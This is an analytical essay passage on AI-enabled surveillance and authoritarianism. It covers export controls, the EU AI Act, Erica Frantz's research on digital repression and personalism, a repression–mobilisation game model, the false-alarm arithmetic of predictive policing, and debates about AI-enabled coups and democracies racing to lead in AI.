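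Controls on biometric exports have moved more slowly. In July 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a licence requirement for facial recognition systems designed for mass surveillance, four years after it first consulted on wider biometric controls. The proposal did not bind exporters.

Since September 2021, the European Union's dual-use regulation has let national authorities require an export licence for cyber-surveillance products that are not on its control list if they may be used for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. The regulation defines cyber-surveillance products as those specially designed for covert surveillance through information and telecommunications systems, which fits spyware much better than street cameras.

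The United States, Australia, Denmark and Norway launched the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative in December 2021 to align national policies. More than 20 governments endorsed its code of conduct in 2023 and promised to consider human rights when deciding on export licences. However, the code is voluntary, and China, the largest exporter of surveillance AI, does not take part.

American policy has since become less favourable to joint standards of this kind. In his introduction to the Carnegie collection *Digital Democracy in a Divided Global Landscape*, Feldstein (2025) contrasts the Biden administration's strategy of "digital solidarity" with Vice President JD Vance's February 2025 speech in Paris, which put American primacy in AI first. Lillian Nalwoga writes in the same collection that Ghana, Malawi, Nigeria and Zambia reportedly spend a combined $1 billion a year on digital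 surveillance, with suppliers that include American and British firms as well as Chinese ones.

Controls on advanced AI chips are a separate policy from limits on surveillance products. The United States has restricted sales of these chips to China since October 2022, chiefly to slow the development of China's military and its most capable AI. Facial recognition runs on much simpler hardware, so the chip controls are weak evidence of whether limits on surveillance products would work.

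### Rules within democracies

If a government's use of the technology depends on its institutions, laws in the buying country matter at least as much as limits on the seller. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor moved toward this view in their 2023 chapter for Ogden and Hagen, because regime type predicts digital repression so well. They also report that democracies use less digital repression as they grow richer, and suggest this is because richer democracies tend to have stronger institutions that hold governments to account. In dictatorships, greater wealth goes with more digital capacity but not with any change in repression.

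The link with regime type is partly a matter of definition. Democracy ratings usually include freedom of expression, so a government that censors the internet will score lower for that reason alone. The finding on wealth is more informative, but it does not show which institution or law makes the difference.

Frantz and Kendall-Taylor are also more cautious in the chapter than in the 2020 essay about linking digital tools to democratic backsliding. They write that "less is known" about democracies and that there are signs the tools "may be" contributing. They also concede that research has not shown which laws would prevent abuse, so they argue for legal safeguards from examples and general reasoning about courts and watchdogs.

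Some of these examples are encouraging. In Malta, citizens objected to facial recognition in a project with Huawei. Greitens reports that the project's director then promised that Huawei would not operate the equipment and that the data would stay in the country. In Greece, scrutiny came only after the abuse. Ogden and Hagen recount that the intelligence service monitored a financial journalist in 2020 and that officials authorised a wiretap of an opposition leader. The head of the service and a senior aide to the prime minister resigned after journalists exposed the surveillance.

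Formal safeguards can also fail in daily use. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems, including licence-plate readers in the United States, facial recognition vans in Britain and a policing platform in China. They found gaps in regulation in both democracies and autocracies, along with users who ignored the rules meant to ensure human oversight. When several bodies shared a system, responsibility could become so dispersed that nobody was accountable. The study identifies weak points that a law should cover, but six cases chosen partly for their public documentation can't show how common these failures are. The researchers also did not compare the scale of harm, so their findings don't show that democracies and autocracies are equally repressive.

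The EU's AI Act is the most detailed attempt at such a law. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using AI to identify people remotely and in real time in public places. Member states may still let police use it to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A court or independent authority must normally approve each use beforehand. Police may also run facial recognition on recorded footage under separate conditions, and the Act exempts systems used solely for national security.

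That exemption matters because intelligence services can do much of the political surveillance that worries Frantz and her co-authors, as the Greek case shows. The Act also governs AI sold or used in the EU, so it does not stop a European company from building a system for foreign police that would be illegal for European police to use. Such sales are left to export law.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention is closer to the shared democratic standard the co-authors wanted, because countries outside Europe can join and the United States was among the first to sign. It requires AI used by public authorities to be consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. However, it contains no specific ban on facial recognition, and governments need not apply it to activities that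 protect their national security. A signature alone does not bind a country, and the convention needed five ratifications to take effect.

Technical standards may influence more buyers than either text, because countries without detailed laws often adopt them. Brookings' *Geopolitical implications of AI and digital surveillance adoption* reports that only Chinese companies had proposed facial recognition standards at the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations body for telecommunications. The brief recommends that the US State Department work with technical experts on rival proposals, and that democracies first prove they can use these tools responsibly at home.

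## How writers on AI risk use the argument about entrenched power

Export rules and domestic laws deal with surveillance tools that governments already use. Writers on AI risk have the larger worry that more capable AI could let a ruler or regime keep power permanently. They seldom cite Frantz on this, although she has spent her career studying why dictatorships end.

Academic researchers cite her more. Schlumberger, Edel and colleagues (2023), in *How Authoritarianism Transforms*, list both 2020 works among studies of how technology affects protest and how long regimes last. Sania and colleagues draw mainly on an older article, *A Dictator's Toolkit* (2014), in which Frantz and Kendall-Taylor examined how dictators combine repression with co-optation (buying support). They use it to argue that surveillance and intimidation deter opposition before it forms. They cite the 2020 working paper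 once, among works on what AI systems can do, and do not use its results.

Two works closer to the AI-risk debate cite neither Frantz nor Kendall-Taylor. One is *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that address global problems. The other is *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, in which Barez, Friend and colleagues (2025) argue that AI strengthens executives and erodes basic rights, in democracies too. They ask machine-learning researchers to develop protections such as stronger privacy guarantees, explanations of automated decisions that a court could check, and tools that hide a face from recognition software.

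### From a longer life to an indefinite one

Stable totalitarianism is a hypothetical regime with total control over society that lasts indefinitely. 80,000 Hours puts the risk over the next century at about 0.3 percent. It gets this figure by multiplying three guesses: a 25 percent chance that technology makes such a regime possible, a 25 percent chance that someone then tries to create one, and a 5 percent chance that the attempt succeeds. The organisation says it is very unsure of all three.

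Frantz and her co-authors made a much smaller claim. In their comparison, regimes with more digital repression had a yearly risk of collapse of about 2.5 percent, compared with 3.8 percent for those with less. At a constant 2.5 percent, a regime would have about an 8 percent chance of lasting a century and practically no chance of lasting a thousand years. To have a 50 percent chance of lasting a thousand years, it would need a yearly risk of about 0.07 percent, roughly 36 times lower. So even firm evidence that digital tools prolong dictatorships would not show that AI could make one permanent, because AI would have to prevent almost all the ways regimes end.

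Frantz's evidence bears most directly on protest as a way for regimes to fall. A permanent regime would have to stop every movement before it grew large, but she and her co-authors found only a modest reduction in protest. In Iran, cameras fell well short of that standard. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes how the government used AI-driven street cameras to enforce its dress code after the protests that began in 2022. Women kept defying the code, and in January 2026 millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. The regime survived through extreme violence that may have killed more than 30,000 people.

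A coup depends on people inside the regime, so to protect a ruler from one, AI would have to expose the plotters or make the cooperation of insiders unnecessary. A conspiring general is much harder to spot than a corrupt mayor whom citizens complain about online, and the index that Frantz and colleagues built does not measure the surveillance of insiders. 80,000 Hours points out that military leaders have sometimes refused orders they thought tyrannical, and that autonomous weapons would remove this check. But such weapons could also make some coups easier by helping any insider who gained control of them.

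Dictators who hold votes sometimes lose because they misjudge the public. Dragu and Lupu (2020) recall in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* that Augusto Pinochet expected to win Chile's 1988 referendum on extending his rule, but lost. Software that gauged opinion accurately could help a ruler avoid this mistake, though frightened people may hide their views online too. Frantz and her co-authors' survival estimates cover collapse in general, so they can't show whether such software prevents electoral defeats.

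Their evidence has no bearing on war. Foreign armies defeated Nazi Germany, Mussolini's Italy and the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia. AI would remove this danger only if it gave one state such a large military advantage that no rival could threaten it.

The last route is succession. 80,000 Hours suggests that a dictator could leave an AI system in charge of the army and the surveillance network, with copies and error correction to keep its goals constant. But a ruler's death may threaten a regime less than its profile implies, because many of the regimes in Frantz's data set outlived their founders. The Kim family, for example, has ruled North Korea for more than 75 years through three leaders. New leaders can still change a regime from within, as Mikhail Gorbachev did in the Soviet Union, so rulers who wanted their regime to stay the same forever would have to solve the problem of succession.

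### A model in which technology helps both sides

Digital technology also helps a regime's opponents, and the net effect depends on how each side responds to the other. Dragu and Lupu model this as a game between a government and an opposition group. The government chooses how much effort to put into preventive repression, meaning surveillance, censorship and other measures that stop opponents before they can organise, and the opposition chooses how much to put into mobilising people. Better technology makes both easier.

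The government falls only if prevention fails and the opposition then succeeds. In the simplest version of the model, the government's effort *r* is the probability that prevention works, and the opposition's effort *p* is the probability that it topples the government if prevention fails. The chance of downfall is therefore (1 − *r*) × *p*. Each side's costs rise with the square of its effort and fall as the level of technology, *t*, rises.

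The government does best by setting *r* = *t* × *p*, so it represses more when it expects a more active opposition. The opposition does best by setting *p* = *t* × (1 − *r*), so it does less when it expects more repression. Solving the two equations together gives *r* = *t*² / (1 + *t*²) and *p* = *t* / (1 + *t*²), and a chance of downfall of *t* / (1 + *t*²)². A few values show the pattern:

| Technology (*t*) | Repression (*r*) | Opposition effort (*p*) | Chance of downfall |
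|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 18% |
| 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 32% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 8% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3% |

As *t* rises, repression keeps increasing, but the danger to the government first grows and then shrinks, peaking at *t* = 0.58 (1/√3). Dragu and Lupu say that beyond this point, fear of repression leads the opposition to reduce its effort. By their own formulas, however, the opposition's effort keeps increasing until *t* = 1. Between the two points, the opposition's chances fall because repression grows faster than its effort.

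The result depends on who can use the technology. If it helps only the government, as facial recognition may, the chance of the regime's downfall drops from the start. Repression still rises when the technology helps only the opposition, because the government expects more trouble. The regimes in the strongest position are therefore those that can admit the first kind of technology and block the second. Dragu and Lupu name China and Russia as states with well-developed means of doing this.

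Frantz and her co-authors found no clear effect on survival when they followed regimes over time. This could be partly because some regimes were below the turning point and others above it, so that opposite effects cancelled out. But their test was also weak, and nobody has measured where any country lies on this scale.

The two works disagree more clearly about violence. Dragu and Lupu suggest that better prevention could reduce mass killings and arrests of protesters, because there would be fewer protests. Frantz and her co-authors found that torture and political killing rise with digital repression. Some of that violence may be preventive, such as the torture of a suspected organiser. Dragu and Lupu's model does not separate this kind of violence from surveillance or censorship.

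The model gives little support to the idea of a permanent regime, because the chance of downfall approaches zero only as technology improves without limit, and the game is played only once. A regime that faced even a 3 percent chance of downfall every year would probably fall within 25 years.

### The false-alarm problem

Preventive repression requires a government to know whom to stop. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that AI cannot reliably find unknown opponents in a large population, because any system that scores people for risk needs a threshold above which the police act. Lowering that threshold catches more opponents but also more innocent people.

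The problem is severe because active opponents are rare. Suppose that 100 people in a population of one million are organising against the government, and that the software detects 99 percent of organisers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It will flag 99 organisers and 9,999 other people, so fewer than one in a hundred people flagged will be organisers. A stricter setting that detects 80 percent of organisers and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else would flag 80 organisers and about 1,000 others, but it would miss 20 organisers.

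These numbers conflict with the claim by Frantz and colleagues, in the 2020 working paper, that digital surveillance achieves the goals of traditional repression "without the collateral damage", meaning the resentment that a regime creates when it punishes people indiscriminately. If the police arrested everyone on the first list, they would create about 10,000 grievances to catch 99 people.

The best reply is that police don't have to arrest everyone on the list. The software has narrowed a million people down to about 10,000, whom officers can look at more closely. If a second check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would leave 98 organisers and 100 others. In practice, the two checks would often make the same mistakes, since an innocent person with suspicious friends would look suspicious both times. Anastasopoulos and Lian also warn that human review creates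 a backlog, but software that can read and summarise files would shorten it.

Governments can also begin with people they already suspect, and Anastasopoulos and Lian concede that AI works well in such cases. If 100 organisers were among 10,000 known associates of the opposition, the original software would flag 99 organisers and 99 others. Moscow's police have used facial recognition in this way. According to Sania and colleagues, by 2022 the metro's face-payment system, Sfera, had helped police detain 141 residents for protesting, and many past protesters reported arrests just before major holidays. The police had a record of who had already protested, so they did not have to predict who might become a dissident.

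Some regimes also tolerate errors on a huge scale, because a state willing to imprison a large part of a minority has little need for accuracy. In Xinjiang, the policing platform gathers data with advanced cameras and sensors, but investigators found that simple rules determined whom to detain, rather than machine-learning predictions.

Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they call a perfect police state "mathematically out of reach". Their arithmetic depends on the error rate, and a system that wrongly flagged one person in a million would flag only one innocent person in the example. Their other two reasons for doubt are better because they don't depend on a fixed error rate. People change their behaviour once they learn what the software looks for, and local officials distort the data to please their superiors.

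Their main Chinese example is also weaker than it looks, because it involved deliberate repression of known people rather than a false alarm. In 2022, officials in Henan reportedly turned the Covid health codes of bank depositors red to stop them travelling to a protest, which damaged trust in the codes. On balance, the false-alarm problem undermines the claim that digital surveillance causes no collateral damage, but not the claim that it causes less than indiscriminate violence does.

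### Personalism and AI-enabled coups

Elected leaders can also entrench themselves, a danger Frantz examines in her recent work on personalism, the concentration of power in one leader. In democracies she looks only at the leader's control over the party, while in dictatorships she also looks at control over the security forces. She explained the argument in a podcast interview, Democracy Paradox's *Erica Frantz Says Personality Parties are Democracies' Latest Threat* (2026).

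In a traditional party, senior members have careers that do not depend on the leader, so they are freer to object. Britain's Conservatives, for example, eventually turned against Boris Johnson. In a party that a leader created or controls, members have much more to lose by objecting. Their silence also affects voters, who rarely have time to study constitutional changes and rely on politicians they trust to tell them when something is wrong. Frantz and her co-authors measure a leader's control before the leader takes office, using signs such as who founded and funds the party and who chooses its candidates. That way, they don't label a leader personalist only because that leader later damaged democracy.

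Leaders usually start by weakening the courts or other limits on executive power, which alarms few people, and later change electoral rules. As Frantz puts it, "a little bit of power leads to more power", because each gain makes the leader harder to challenge. She considers El Salvador to have been authoritarian since 2024, after Nayib Bukele, who had founded his own party, used state resources against his opponents. Elections early in this process are therefore the best opportunity to stop it, as Brazilians did when they voted out Jair Bolsonaro.

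Personalism does not always lead to democratic decline. Emmanuel Macron also founded his own party, yet Frantz sees no comparable decline in France. She suggests this may be because he appointed qualified people whose careers did not depend on loyalty to him.

Frantz suspects that social media has encouraged personalism, because candidates can reach voters without a party's local branches, but she says she knows of no research that tests this. She does not discuss AI in the interview.

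Others may infer a connection to AI-enabled coups from Frantz's work. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue that AI could let a small group seize power without the many people whose help a coup has always required. Frantz's research gives some reason to take this seriously, because it shows that leaders do more damage when the people around them can't or won't refuse. If AI systems did the work of officials and soldiers, a leader wouldn't need the cooperation of appointees, whether loyal or independent. But the elected leaders she studies gain power over years, with real public support, so their record can't show how likely a small group is to seize power suddenly.

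### Whether democracies should try to lead in AI

If AI can help a ruler keep power, it matters who develops it first. In 2020 Frantz and her co-authors wanted the United States to lead partly so that it could shape norms. Writers on AI risk are more concerned with military power. 80,000 Hours warns that the first state with far superior AI might be able to dominate its rivals. If that state were a dictatorship, it would no longer need to fear defeat in war. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that a coalition of democracies should therefore seek a clear advantage by developing AI quickly and limiting its rivals' access to advanced chips.

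This is a reason to prevent conquest, but a democratic lead would do little about repression inside China. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that a dictatorship could copy, buy or steal technology invented elsewhere. It may not even need the best models, since Sania and colleagues found that AI can support authoritarian practices without being highly capable or accurate. An American lead in frontier AI would therefore leave the systems in Xinjiang and Moscow working.

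Critics of an AI race argue that it weakens safety. A developer that fears losing has a reason to shorten its tests, and an army has a reason to give software more control over weapons if that makes it faster than its enemy. Only a large lead could give the country in front time to be careful, and neither side can be sure how large the gap is. Barez and colleagues worry that even research meant to protect citizens could serve economic and military competition "under the pretext of 'anti-authoritarianism'".

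The race has not produced the norms hoped for in the 2020 essay either. In April 2026, Anastasopoulos and Lian wrote that the United States and China both treat AI mostly as an area of national security competition, and that neither has prioritized global limits on using it for repression.

A lead in AI could also concentrate power at home. In one scenario in the 80,000 Hours profile, a leader in a democracy uses advanced AI to disable rivals and institutions. The profile cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who guessed that there was a 5 percent chance of a totalitarian world government emerging in the next thousand years and lasting at least a thousand years. He lowered this to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries did not decrease, and raised it to 25 percent if only one remained. On this view, any single state's dominance is dangerous, including a democracy's.

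Institutions can still restrain governments that use AI. Of the six systems Sania and colleagues compared, officials formally dismantled only one, Amsterdam's welfare-fraud detector, after audits found bias. But the case for an American lead assumes that such restraints will hold in the United States. In her February 2026 interview, Frantz said President Trump's efforts to purge the military resembled, to some degree, what she would expect in an autocracy.
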